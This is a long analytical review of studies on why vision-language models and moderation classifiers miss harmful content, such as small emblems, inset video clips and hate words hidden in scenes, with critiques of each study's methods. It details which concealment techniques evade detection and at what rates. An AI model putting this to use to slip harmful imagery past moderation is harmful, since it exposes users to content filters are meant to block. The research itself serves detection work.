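The model lost at most 5.7 points to that mask, apparently because the rest of the picture gives enough information to answer many of the questions. But if a photo contains a single 60-pixel emblem, a large mask covering a random quarter of the photo would hide the emblem roughly a quarter of the time, and nothing else in the photo would reveal it.

### Covering one region of a meme at a time

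Masks can also help researchers investigate why a classifier made a mistake. *Zero shot VLMs for hate meme detection* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2024) used them on a real harm-classification task. It tested five open VLMs, all since replaced, on 2,209 memes from four collections covering hate, misogyny, and harmful content about US politics and COVID-19. The best model, LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters, was given definitions of the two labels and a transcript of the meme's text, but it classified only 56% to 68% of memes correctly, depending on the collection. Random guessing would be right about half the time.

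The researchers then examined 799 memes that this model had misclassified:

1. A program called SLIC divided each meme into 5 to 12 regions of neighboring pixels with similar colors.
2. The researchers turned one region white and left the rest of the meme alone.
3. They gave the covered meme to the model again, with the same type of prompt.
4. They repeated this for each region and noted whether any of the covers produced the official label.

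Each meme fell into one of four groups, which the researchers inspected by hand.

| Original error | Did any cover correct it? | What the researchers often found |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Yes | Harmless memes that placed people beside animals, contained swear words, or showed distorted faces of women |
| False alarm | No | Memes that really did look harmful, which suggests that the official label was wrong |
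| Miss | Yes | Memes with tiny text, many objects or many colors, and some with nudity |
| Miss | No | Memes with implied hate, such as a cheerful picture of a woman with a joke about kitchen work, and invented conversations between politicians |

Rizwan and colleagues conclude that some regions had misled the model and that covering them made it rely on the relevant parts instead. The exception was false alarms on the political and COVID-19 memes, where they found no regular pattern in what the successful covers hid. The later published version, *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models* (Rizwan, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), again uses the method to interpret errors.

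The explanation is plausible for a harmless meme that shows a person beside an ape. A model might associate that pairing with racist memes and flag the meme whatever its text means. Covering the ape would remove the surface cue without changing the correct verdict. But the 2024 paper doesn't give the number of memes in each group, so its finding can't be stated more precisely than "sometimes."

### Could the corrections be chance?

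Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0, the model always picks the most probable word. At 1.0, it picks each word in proportion to its probability, so a model that assigns 95% to "hateful" and 5% to "not hateful" will answer "not hateful" about once in 20 runs. Rizwan and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 for two of their models and to 1.0 for the other three, including the LLaVA model in the masking test. They give no separate setting for the masking runs, which suggests that those runs also used 1.0. They don't report any repeat runs on the uncovered memes.

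This matters because each meme had several chances to change. If a model reverses its verdict with probability *p* on any rerun, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one reversal in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With a 5% reversal rate and ten masked versions per meme, about 40% of memes (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would appear to have a distracting region even if the masks had no effect.

| Reversal rate on a plain rerun | 5 regions | 10 regions | 12 regions |
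|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 46% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 72% |

The true reversal rate is unknown. A rate of 5% is plausible, since a LLaVA model in *UnsafeBench* changed about that share of its verdicts under almost invisible noise. The rate could be higher here, because the researchers selected memes that the model had got wrong, and many of those may have been close calls. But if the rate varied between memes, fewer of them would show a chance reversal for the same average rate. For example, if half of the memes never changed on a rerun and half changed 10% of the time, the average rate would still be 5%, but only 33% of the memes would show a chance reversal in ten runs.

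False alarms that no cover corrected tended to be truly hateful memes, while those that a cover corrected tended to be harmless. Random sampling could also produce this pattern. A model is probably more certain about openly hateful memes, so its verdict on them rarely changes, while its verdicts on ambiguous memes change easily with or without a cover.

The researchers masked only the memes that the model had misclassified, not the roughly 1,300 it had classified correctly. This is a further problem because, with two possible labels, any change to a wrong verdict counts as a correction. If masking reversed 10% of all verdicts regardless of what it hid, it would correct about 80 of the 799 errors and create about 130 new ones, but the test would record only the corrections.

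The prompt also weakens one of Rizwan and colleagues' explanations. They attribute some corrections to covering words such as "girlfriend", but the prompt included a transcript of the meme's text from the original dataset. Unless they edited that transcript for each mask, which they don't mention doing, the model could still read the word after its region of the image had turned white.

Repeating each run would have greatly reduced the effect of chance. *Detecting and Correcting Hate Speech in Multimodal Memes* (2023), an earlier study of a similar task, took the majority verdict of five trials. If each trial has a 5% chance of giving the opposite answer, a majority of five does so about 0.1% of the time. Across ten masked versions, the chance of at least one false correction falls from 40% to about 1%, but this requires 50 model runs per meme. Setting the temperature to 0 takes less computation,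 and Saxena and colleagues chose fixed outputs of this kind for the nine models in the table above. However, Rizwan and colleagues report that lower temperatures made their models less accurate.

Repeating a test can show that a mask has a real effect, but not that hiding the content caused it. A white patch also adds a new object to the image, and any patch might change a close decision. A full test needs control masks to separate these effects.

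### Searching for the regions that change a verdict

In *Image Safeguarding*, Bethany, Wherry and colleagues (2024) look for a small set of regions in a disturbing image that a platform could blur or block, leaving the rest visible. The aim is to help moderators and police investigators, who often need to see background details, such as a landmark or a tattoo, without viewing the worst of the image.

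Their system uses a VLM to describe the image, but it searches for regions with a conventional image classifier, ResNet-50, which the researchers trained separately for sexual content, cyberbullying and self-harm. A program divides the image into regions, and a second method estimates how much each region contributed to the classifier's result. The system covers the region with the highest estimate and runs the classifier again. If the result is still "unsafe", it covers the next region too, and continues until the result changes or it has tried ten regions. Checking every combination would take far too long because an image with 25 regions has more than 33 million of them.

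The researchers tested the search on 585 images. It changed the verdict on 81.8% of them and covered an average of 40.1% of each image.

| Type of image | Verdict changed | Average share of the picture covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 90.6% | 35.0% |
| Cyberbullying | 82.0% | 35.2% |
| Self-harm | 72.8% | 50.1% |

A ResNet-50 classifier always gives the same image the same score, so random word choice can't explain these changes. A successful search shows that this classifier flags the original image but not the covered one.

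A changed verdict doesn't establish that the covered image is safe. The paper's introduction describes the 81.8% as the accuracy of finding "only the unsafe regions", but the experiment counted changed verdicts. Human evaluators checked the VLM's descriptions, but the paper reports no similar check of the covered images. The new verdict is correct only if the cover hides everything the policy prohibits. Otherwise, the classifier has missed prohibited content that is still visible, and a moderator who trusted the result would see what the system should have hidden.

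The covered regions also may not be the smallest set that would change the verdict. If the verdict changes only when the system covers the fifth region, that region alone might have been enough, but the search never tests this by uncovering the other four. The paper doesn't compare the chosen regions with random covers of the same size. Covering 40% of a picture would probably change some verdicts, whichever part was covered.

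The tool that divides the picture into regions strongly affects the result. For sexually explicit images, the success rate ranged from 19.9% to 90.6% across five such tools with the same classifier. For self-harm images, the average share of the picture covered ranged from 24.6% to 70.6%. The method for estimating each region's contribution made little difference, and four of the five methods that Bethany and colleagues tried gave identical figures. The outline of a covered area therefore partly reflects how the tool divided the picture, so it can't be read as a map of the classifier's reasons.

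Finding even a very small region that reliably changes the verdict when covered doesn't show why the verdict changes. If covering a hand turns "cyberbullying" into "safe", the classifier may have recognised a rude gesture, or it may flag any hand raised toward the camera. Testing it on photos of harmless gestures would help distinguish these explanations. The result would still apply only to ResNet-50, because a VLM that flagged the same photo might have relied on a different part of it.

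## Why are small or peripheral parts of an image missed?

A VLM can miss a small harmful detail because resizing erases it, because the model gives it little weight relative to the rest of the picture, or because the language model leaves it out of the answer. Tests on ordinary pictures have found evidence of all three causes, but results differ on which is most common. Only a few studies have used harmful images.

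### Telling the causes apart

A model will output "safe" whether it never received the 60-pixel symbol or received it but didn't use it, so the verdict alone doesn't show why the symbol was missed. Changing the image or the question can help separate these causes.

| Where the detail is lost | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|
| Resizing removes it | An enlarged crop from the original file corrects the answer, but the same crop from the shrunken copy doesn't |
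| The model encodes it but gives it little weight | Darkening or removing the rest of the picture corrects the answer, although the detail is no larger |
| The language model has it but leaves it out | The model identifies the detail when asked about it directly, but its verdict on the same picture ignores it |

The last two causes are hard to separate, because a direct question also draws attention to the detail. Some models also tend to say yes to any question. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) tested models on factual questions about landmarks, celebrities, plants and animals. To account for this tendency, the study counted a subject as recognised only if the model said yes to its name and no to three wrong names of the same kind. A model answering at random would pass about 6% of the time (1 in 16).

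If a model recognised the subject but answered the factual question wrongly, Vo and colleagues asked again with the subject's name in the question. They also gradually degraded pictures to find where recognition failed. They caution that these checks show at which step a model fails but don't prove why. A tester could apply the same approach to moderation by asking the model about the emblem, and about three emblems that aren't in the image, before asking for its verdict.

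### Too little detail or too little attention?

In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) measured how the size of a detail affects accuracy. They sorted 4,370 questions about text in photos by the share of the photo that the answer occupied. Answers in the small group covered less than 0.5% of the photo, and those in the large group covered at least 5%. They asked each question first with the photo alone, then with the photo and an enlarged crop around the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

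| Model | Small, photo alone | Small, with crop | Large, photo alone | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12 | 56 | 36 | 46 |
| InstructBLIP | 22 | 70 | 45 | 53 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39 | 70 | 51 | 57 |
| Qwen-VL | 56 | 70 | 69 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 76 | 69 | 72 |

All five models are old, and the gap between small and large text was already much narrower for GPT-4o than for BLIP-2. Even so, the crop raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points on small text and less than 3 on large text. The 60-pixel symbol in the earlier example covers 0.11% of its photo, so it would be among the smaller items in the small group.

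A crop supplies more detail, but it also shows the model where to look. To separate the two effects, Zhang and colleagues examined attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its input. They compared the attention inside the box around the answer with the average for boxes of the same size across the picture. In the four open models, most layers gave the correct area more attention than average, and by about as much when the model answered incorrectly. They conclude that the models usually found the right place but couldn't make out the detail.

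That conclusion is weaker for very small content, because the attention figures are averages over all the questions, and only 18% were in the small group. The questions also specified what to find, whereas a moderation prompt that lists 24 categories of harm gives much less guidance about where to look.

Newer models that cut images into tiles receive a small object twice, once in a detailed tile and once in a small copy of the whole image. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) tested how InternVL3.5-8B uses the two copies. The test replaced the tokens covering an object with neutral ones in one copy at a time, then asked the model to draw a box around the object. For small objects, success fell by 64.8% when the tokens were replaced in the whole-image copy and by 54.3% when they were replaced in the tiles. For large objects, the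 first change lowered success by 26.1% and the second slightly improved it. Small objects thus depended on both copies, which suggests that turning tiling off to save computation would reduce accuracy mainly on small content. The test used everyday objects and excluded the very smallest.

Clutter can also cause misses even when the target stays the same size. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (Burden, Prunty and colleagues, 2025) adapted search tasks from psychology for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 90B. In one task, the model had to name the quarter of the picture containing the largest circle, so random guessing would score 25%. When the target was clearly larger than the other circles, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time, regardless of how many there were. When the target was only slightly larger, GPT-4o averaged 43%, and its accuracy fell as the number of circles grew.

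In another task, the three models looked for a 2 among 5s, or a 5 among 2s, with up to 99 other digits. GPT-4o scored 85% when the target had its own color, again however many digits there were. When all the digits were the same color, extra digits lowered its accuracy. People who saw the pictures briefly showed a similar pattern, but the other two models did worse and followed it less closely.

The extra shapes didn't reduce the number of pixels in the target, so poor resolution alone can't explain the decline. Crowding may have contributed by putting parts of two digits into the same patch. But the pictures contained enough information for better answers, because training GPT-4o on 100 or 1,000 examples of the same-color task raised its accuracy substantially, even on pictures with more digits than any in the training set. If the same is true of real photos, a model may easily find a red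 emblem on a plain wall but miss the same emblem among other logos.

There is less evidence about position than about size. *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) found that all seven models it tested were markedly less accurate on smaller objects and text. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier work had also found blind spots, places in the picture where accuracy drops, but these need not be at the edge. Image preparation can affect the edges more directly. A system that crops a photo to a square would remove the edges before the model received the image. LLaVA-1.5 instead pads the photo to a square, which keeps them.

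### Information that the model has but doesn't use

A probe is a small program that researchers train to read information from a model's internal vectors. If a probe can recover a detail that the model's answer gets wrong, the model encoded the detail but failed to use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) uses probes to estimate how often this happens with questions about an object's color, material or shape. For example, if the model answers "green" when a traffic light is red, the probe checks at each layer whether the image tokens covering the light correspond more closely to "red" than to other colors.

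The probe found the correct information in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6-7B's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. It could be wrong, though, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated how low the true share might be. They changed the pictures to make the object harder to see, for example by blurring or partly covering it, and ran the probe again. Their limit is:

share of errors not encoded ≤ share where the probe finds nothing ÷ share where it finds nothing after the change

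The division corrects for cases where the probe finds information that isn't really there. LLaVA's published figures imply that the probe found nothing in about 69% of cases after the change:

15.6% ÷ 69% ≈ 22.5%

At least 77.5% of LLaVA's errors and 61.0% of Qwen's would then involve information that the model had encoded. These minimums assume that the probe is at least as likely to find nothing when the information is missing as when the object is only harder to see.

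Veikherman and colleagues also increased the models' attention to the object. This corrected errors twice as often when the probe had found the information as when it hadn't, which supports their explanation. But the probe, unlike the models, had the object's location from human annotators. The researchers also didn't select objects for being small, so a 10-pixel emblem could easily belong to the minority of cases in which the encoder never recorded the necessary detail.

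In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with questions about text in photos and documents. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that models gave the correct area extra attention even when the answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of poor resolution, and Liu and colleagues as a sign that models perceive the evidence but don't use it. Attention measurements can't settle the disagreement, because a model may attend strongly to an area that is too blurred to read.

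Liu and colleagues' second experiment is more informative because added detail can't explain its result. They darkened the parts of each picture that had received little attention, without enlarging anything, and asked the question again. The share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 points across eight models.

For the four LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, however, the researchers used Qwen2.5-VL's attention to choose what to darken, so those results show that highlighting helped, but not that the models had found the evidence themselves. The four Qwen and Gemma models, which used their own attention, gained an average of 5.5 points. Across all eight models, darkening removed only about 16% of errors, far less than the share that Veikherman and colleagues attribute to unused information. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and darkening may be a weak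 way to make a model use information it already has.

### Harmful photos arranged in grids

*UnsafeBench*, the earlier comparison of harm classifiers, includes a small test of how size affects the detection of harmful content in photos. It had found that classifiers often misjudged AI-generated pictures made up of several smaller images, so it took 40 real photos, 20 sexual and 20 violent, that older classifiers had correctly flagged. It rebuilt each photo in 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 grids, and also made versions that looked like oil paintings. After it discarded cases in which the editing had changed the content, 17 photos and 153 variations remained, including 51 grids.

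The three classifiers were NudeNet and NSFW_Detector, which detect sexual content, and Q16, which detects violence among other harms. Accuracy generally fell as the photos were split into more tiles. Each tile in a 4 × 4 grid has a sixteenth of the picture's area, so the result is consistent with small content being harder to detect. The grid also adds borders and an unusual layout, either of which could have lowered accuracy.

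The test used 17 photos, so a single changed verdict moves a classifier's score by 6 points, or more if the classifier was tested on only one type of content. The researchers chose photos that the classifiers got right, so accuracy could only stay the same or fall. None of the three classifiers was a VLM, but two were built on CLIP, which LLaVA-1.5 also uses as its vision encoder, so some of the weakness might carry over to VLMs. The test included no harmless grids, so it can't show whether the layout also causes false alarms.

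### Harmful insets in videos

The most detailed evidence on how the size of harmful content affects detection comes from video. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2025) tested five open models that answer questions about videos. They added violent, criminal or pornographic clips to 200 ordinary videos and asked each model whether the video contained that kind of content. The omission rate is the share of altered videos for which the model answered no.

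In one test, the harmful clip played throughout the video in an inset covering 4% of the frame, a size the researchers considered clearly visible to people.

| Model | Violence | Crime | Pornography | Average omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 100% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 97% | 74% | 41% | 71% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-32B | 98% | 73% | 65% | 79% |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 98% | 98% | 100% | 99% |
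| ShareGPT4Video | 96% | 97% | 100% | 98% |

Larger insets lowered the omission rate for the three LLaVA models. In a test of LLaVA-Video-7B on 50 videos, the rate fell below 20% for all three kinds of content only when the inset filled a quarter of the frame. Even then, detection of crime was unstable, and the omission rate rose and fell as the inset grew further. Visibility mattered less than size. When a semi-transparent clip covered the whole frame, making it more opaque had little effect on most of the models.

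Enlarging the inset to as much as 9% of the frame hardly changed how VideoLLaMA2 and ShareGPT4Video responded. A model that answered "no" to every question would show the same pattern, with an omission rate of 100% at every size. The researchers tested insets up to the full frame only with LLaVA-Video-7B, so they can't rule out this explanation for the other two models. All the insets were also in the same part of the frame, so the study can't show whether harmful content is harder to detect near the edge than in the middle.

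Cao and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. They compared LLaVA-Video-7B with its vision encoder, SigLIP, using a probe to classify the encoder's output. The test used 300 harmful videos, 100 for each of the three kinds of content, and 100 harmless ones. The encoder and the full model did about equally well on harmless videos, but the full model detected far fewer of the harmful ones. They conclude that the encoder recorded the harmful content and the language model later suppressed it.

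The test supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. LLaVA-Video averages neighboring tokens between the encoder and the language model to save computation, which could have removed the information before it reached the language model. Probes also usually learn from labelled examples of the task, while the full model received only a question. A probe on the averaged tokens would help show which step was responsible.

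Some of the causes apply only to video, not to still images. Video models examine only a selection of frames, so they can skip a short harmful scene entirely. The dozens of frames they do examine also have to share the model's token limit.

Cao and colleagues suggest checking individual frames with image models, which they say typically don't compress tokens. That claim is too broad, because InternVL3.5 merges neighboring tokens much as Qwen3-VL does. Both models' trained networks may still preserve more than simple averaging would. Failure to use encoded information probably carries over to photos, since Veikherman and colleagues found it in image models. The omission rates themselves shouldn't be used as estimates for photos.

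### Marking a region and flagging an image

In *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion*, Hang, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether a VLM can locate what makes an image harmful. They collected 790 images showing illegal activity, sexual content, violence or extremism, and outlined the elements that made each one harmful, such as a syringe or a weapon. They asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw boxes around these elements, using prompts that named what to look for, such as drugs or weapons.

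The model marked a harmful region in only 89% of the harmful images. In a random sample of 100 images, 98% of the regions it marked were correct, and it found about 59% of the harmful elements. It often marked one element and left out others. In one example, it boxed part of a pill bottle and missed the powder and smoke.

Human reviewers judged that 51% of the results omitted some harmful content and that 30% marked all of it accurately. These figures are approximate, because the four ratings add up to 94% overall and 110% for violent images. The 59% may also understate what the model found, since a box counted only if it matched the true outline closely enough.

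The model might still flag some of the remaining 11% of images as harmful, because flagging takes only a yes-or-no answer, while marking requires coordinates, which some models can't provide. In the same study, LLaVA-1.5 always drew a box around the whole image, and Llama 3.2 replied that it couldn't draw boxes. Hang and colleagues don't report how often Qwen's yes-or-no answer was correct on the harmful images, so it is unclear how many of the unmarked images it would have missed.

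Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that shuffling all the image tokens given to InternVL3.5-8B reduced its success at locating objects from 72.6% to 4.7%, but its success at naming them only from 83.3% to 81.2%. A model can therefore recognise that a picture contains a knife without being able to locate it.

A correct flag doesn't prove that the model found the right evidence. Cao and colleagues give examples in which a video model correctly answered that a video contained harmful content, but then described a harmless part of the original video.

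If any weapon breaks the policy, finding one of three weapons is enough for a moderation system to reach the correct verdict. But a system that blurs only the marked regions would leave the other two visible, and under a policy that depends on a combination of objects, the system may have to find all of them.

Hang and colleagues' own method covers regions in turn, as the earlier masking tests did, and measures how the model's probability of answering "harmful" changes, instead of asking the model for boxes. With the same Qwen model, it found 85.8% of the harmful elements. Apparently, some elements that were missing from the boxes still influenced the verdict. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the new method counted elements as found by a different rule. The new method also marked more harmless regions, with a precision of 78%. In one sexual image, it gave people's hair the highest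 harm score, probably because covering the hair disrupted the rest of the scene.

To save time, the method sends only its highest-ranked regions to the VLM. Hang and colleagues say that it favors large regions near the center, on the assumption that harmful content is usually there. (The formula they print would favor regions farther from the center.) The preference for large regions could prevent the VLM from assessing a small emblem separately.

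## Why do models miss words and symbols that people can see?

VLMs often miss a large word or symbol when ordinary parts of the scene form its strokes. The hidden shape may fill most of the picture, so the cause is not too few pixels, unlike with the 60-pixel symbol in the earlier example. Tests up to October 2026 suggest that the vision encoder represents the objects well and the large shape poorly. Removing fine detail often makes the shape readable, though not for every model.

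### Local detail and overall shape

*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known AI-generated picture of people on a busy city street at night. From a distance, their clothes spell out "OBEY".

People can see both the crowd and the word. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, attribute this to Gestalt grouping principles, by which people join broken contours into closed shapes and separate a figure from its background. Squinting or stepping back makes the word easier to see because it blurs the fine edges and textures of faces and buttons (high spatial frequencies) but leaves broad areas of light and dark (low spatial frequencies).

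Suppose a VLM receives a photo 1,024 pixels wide in which light and dark areas form a hidden letter 400 pixels tall. Each Qwen3-VL token covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the letter is 12 or 13 tokens tall, and each of those tokens mainly represents part of a sleeve or a hat. To read the letter, the model has to combine dozens of tokens by their brightness and disregard the clothing. If the photo is shrunk to an eighth of its width, the letter is 50 pixels tall and spans less than two tokens, while the sleeves and hats have mostly disappeared. A model may therefore need lower resolution to read a hidden word, even though it needs higher resolution to recognize a small emblem.

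Training may also favor objects over words and symbols. CLIP, the encoder in many open models, learned by matching pictures to captions, and captions usually describe the most obvious content. Qu and colleagues found that CLIP's vectors for pictures with hidden hate messages grouped by scene, whatever the message, and were closer to a description of the scene than to the message. This result applies directly to systems built on CLIP, such as LLaVA-1.5, but closed models may use different encoders.

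### Harmful posts with a word hidden in the picture

The most detailed test of harm classification on such images is CamHarmTI, a set of more than 4,500 posts that Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) present in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*. Each post contains a harmful sentence with one word missing, and the picture supplies the word. The posts cover hate speech, threats, bullying, extremism and the promotion of self-harm. They contain three kinds of hidden text:

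- In compositional text, parts of the scene together suggest the word. In one beach picture, people, hair and picnic mats spell "die".
- In object-formed text, objects such as shells or leaves plainly spell the word.
- In luminance-modulated text, slightly darker areas of the picture form the word.

As a control, Li and colleagues also showed the models the same wording as plain black text on a white background. They tested 12 models and scored separately whether each model read the hidden word and whether it judged the post harmful. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of words read, followed by the percentage of posts flagged.

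| Model | Plain text | Object-formed | Compositional | Luminance-modulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 / 95 | 70 / 77 | 0.5 / 31 | 5 / 35 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100 / 98 | 74 / 78 | 0.6 / 11 | 4 / 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100 / 79 | 84 / 72 | 0.3 / 1 | 6 / 7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76 / 62 | 54 / 51 | 2.1 / 27 | 5 / 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 77 / 68 | 70 / 58 | 0.4 / 39 | 8 / 44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 96 / 96 | 87 / 85 | 0.3 / 23 | 5 / 24 |
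| Grok 4 | 98 / 93 | 89 / 81 | 1.0 / 6 | 9 / 16 |

No model read more than 2.1% of the compositional words. The paper's abstract gives that figure for GPT-4o, but in the results table it belongs to LLaVA-1.5-7B, and GPT-4o scored 0.3%. LLaVA's percentages are consistent with a test of 194 posts, which would make 2.1% four words. GPT-4o read all of the plain words, 91% of the object-formed words and 7% of the luminance-modulated words.

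The harm scores are harder to interpret. LLaVA-1.5-13B flagged 39% of the compositional posts but read almost none of the words. Li and colleagues had tried to prevent this by selecting posts separately for each model. They kept a post only if the model, given text alone, judged the complete sentence harmful and the incomplete one harmless. A model that couldn't read the hidden word should therefore have flagged very few posts, as Qwen3-VL-30B did. LLaVA may have guessed the missing word, reacted to the picture, or judged the same sentence differently under the new prompt. The test contained no harmless posts, so it can't show whether LLaVA's flags were better than random.

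Models also missed some harm in text they had read. GPT-4o read all of the posts in plain text but flagged only 73% of them. Its rate on object-formed text was almost as high, at 69%, so better reading alone would add little.

The plain-text control also has a weakness, because it removes both the scene and the concealment. Printing the word legibly over the same picture would have shown how much of the loss came from the hidden lettering and how much from a distracting or cheerful background.

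### Were people better?

In the first of two studies with people by Li and colleagues, four participants each searched 300 posts for hidden words. They found 97% of the object-formed words, 96% of the compositional ones and 98% of the luminance-modulated ones. This shows that people can read these pictures when they know there are words to find.

In the second study, 114 participants judged whether posts were harmful, without knowing that the pictures might contain hidden words. Each saw six posts, two of each kind. They were correct 64% to 89% of the time, depending on the kind of text and the device. Ordinary users are more like these participants than those in the first study, so the figures near 100% overstate how many viewers would notice a hidden word.

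People scored higher on phones than on desktop computers, especially for luminance-modulated text (89% against 68%). A smaller screen might help in the same way as stepping back. However, only 17 people used desktops, and the desktop percentages don't match whole numbers of answers, given that each person judged two posts.

The harm scores of people and models are not directly comparable either. The models received a warning that the image contained text that might be harmful, and an instruction not to complete unfinished phrases. The participants received only general guidelines, so some may have guessed the missing word from the rest of the sentence. All six posts were harmful, so a participant who called every post harmful would have scored 100%. The reading scores are a better basis for comparison, and the gap between 96% and 2% is too large for any of these problems to explain.

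### Hate messages in ordinary-looking scenes

Qu and colleagues tested six moderation classifiers and nine VLMs on 1,571 AI-generated pictures, each with a hate slur, slogan or symbol hidden in an ordinary scene. They also tested each system on images that showed the messages openly. The table shows the percentage of images flagged by each of the six classifiers and by two of the VLMs. The VLM figures for hidden messages are averages over three prompts.

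| System | Open slurs and slogans | Open symbols | Hidden slurs and slogans | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 70 | 85 | 20.9 | 24.5 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 65 | 23 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft, multimodal service | 22 | 44 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Microsoft, image service | 0 | 13 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Google SafeSearch | 0 | 15 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 4 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
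| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2 | 87 | 90 | 3.0 | 4.3 |

The commercial services' low scores on hidden messages are weak evidence about the effect of concealment, because most of these services also failed to flag the same messages in plain view. OpenAI's service doesn't accept images for its hate category. GPT-4o's perfect score on the unconcealed messages is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used GPT-4o to choose the messages and discarded those it didn't classify as hateful.

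Comparing open and hidden messages tells us more about the VLMs. Prompting the models to mentally blur the picture and look for patterns hardly helped. LLaVA-Next achieved the highest VLM scores in the study with this prompt, but they were only 10.2% for slurs and slogans and 9.0% for symbols.

Even these small percentages may not reflect real detection. GPT-4o flagged 3% of the pictures that hid harmless digits, about the same rate as for the hateful pictures. Q16 flagged 17% of the digit pictures, only slightly below its 21% to 25% on the hateful ones.

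Qu and colleagues also asked the VLMs to name what was hidden. On 260 pictures with a hidden digit, the best model, Gemini 2, succeeded 9.5% of the time. Neither reluctance to repeat hateful content nor ignorance of extremist symbols can explain a failure to read a digit.

The evidence that people can see the messages comes from three members of the research team, who compared each picture with a known list of messages. They saw the message immediately in 1,031 pictures and only after blurring or shrinking the picture in the other 540. VLMs did almost as badly on the first group as on the second. In the first group, GPT-4o flagged 5% of the slurs and slogans and 4% of the symbols.

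### Models released in 2026

The models in both studies are now old, but newer models showed the same weakness in two later tests. Neither test involved judging harm.

İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026), in *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, made 300 images in which two phrases occupy the same space, one in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. At 512 by 512 pixels, the models transcribed 80% to 100% of the outlined phrases perfectly, but at most 1% of the shaded ones. Ten people read 99.7% of the outlined phrases and 96.3% of the shaded ones.

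A more detailed prompt described how the phrases overlapped and included an instruction to ignore the outlines. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite then reported two phrases for almost every image, but the second was never completely right. The models sometimes found a few correct letters and filled in the rest, but more often produced an unrelated phrase. An operator who tells a classifier that an image contains hidden text may therefore get invented text.

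When İncidelen and colleagues reduced the same images to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read 94% to 100% of the shaded phrases. The small images contain no information that the large ones lack, so the models had failed to use information available at full size. But the researchers never showed the shaded phrases alone at full size, so the cause is unclear. The sharp outlines may have interfered, or the models may have trouble with soft letters that large even when nothing covers them.

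*When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models transcribe hidden text in 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. The text included web domains, contact details and slogans, usually in a mixture of Chinese characters and Latin letters. Scores run from 0 to 100, with partial credit for nearly correct transcriptions. Six people scored 98.6. The table shows the models' scores on the original images and on two reduced versions.

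| Model | Original | One-eighth scale | 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22 | 22 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 28 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24 | 34 | 67 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27 | 38 | 69 |

These images show that the problem occurs on a real service, but not how common it is there. Peng and colleagues wanted examples of real model failures, so their collection is probably harder than a random sample of images with hidden text.

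Shrinking the images more than doubled the scores of Gemini and both Qwen models but didn't help Claude or GPT-6 Astra. The same reduction raised Astra's score from 11 to 44 on another collection of hidden text, so it isn't simply unable to read tiny images. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

### Which part of the model fails?

A larger language model barely helped in CamHarmTI, which suggests that the language model is not the weak point. Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 0.6% of the compositional words and the 7-billion-parameter version read 0.5%. Li and colleagues point out that the two have similar vision encoders and that most of the extra parameters are in the language model.

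They then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 posts of each kind, changing only the vision encoder. The model went from reading 0.5% of compositional words to reading 89%, and from flagging 31% of the posts containing them to flagging 88%. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, reading rose from 2% to 68% and flagging from 27% to 56%.

Such a large gain is possible because the language model already had the other skills it needed. Qwen had read all the plain text and flagged 95% of it. Training apparently taught the encoder to represent a letter made of hair and picnic mats much as it represents a printed letter, which the language model could already use.

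Giving larger models three worked examples in the prompt, without any training, made almost no difference to how well they read. For LLaVA-1.5-13B and Gemma 3, all the reported scores were identical to two decimal places with and without the examples. Such an exact match is suspicious, and the examples may never have reached those models, or someone may have copied the figures by mistake.

Li and colleagues don't report whether the test used words that were absent from training, so Qwen may have learned to recognise only a limited vocabulary. On luminance-modulated text, the trained model read 76% of the words but flagged 87% of the posts, so it flagged at least a tenth of the posts without reading them correctly.

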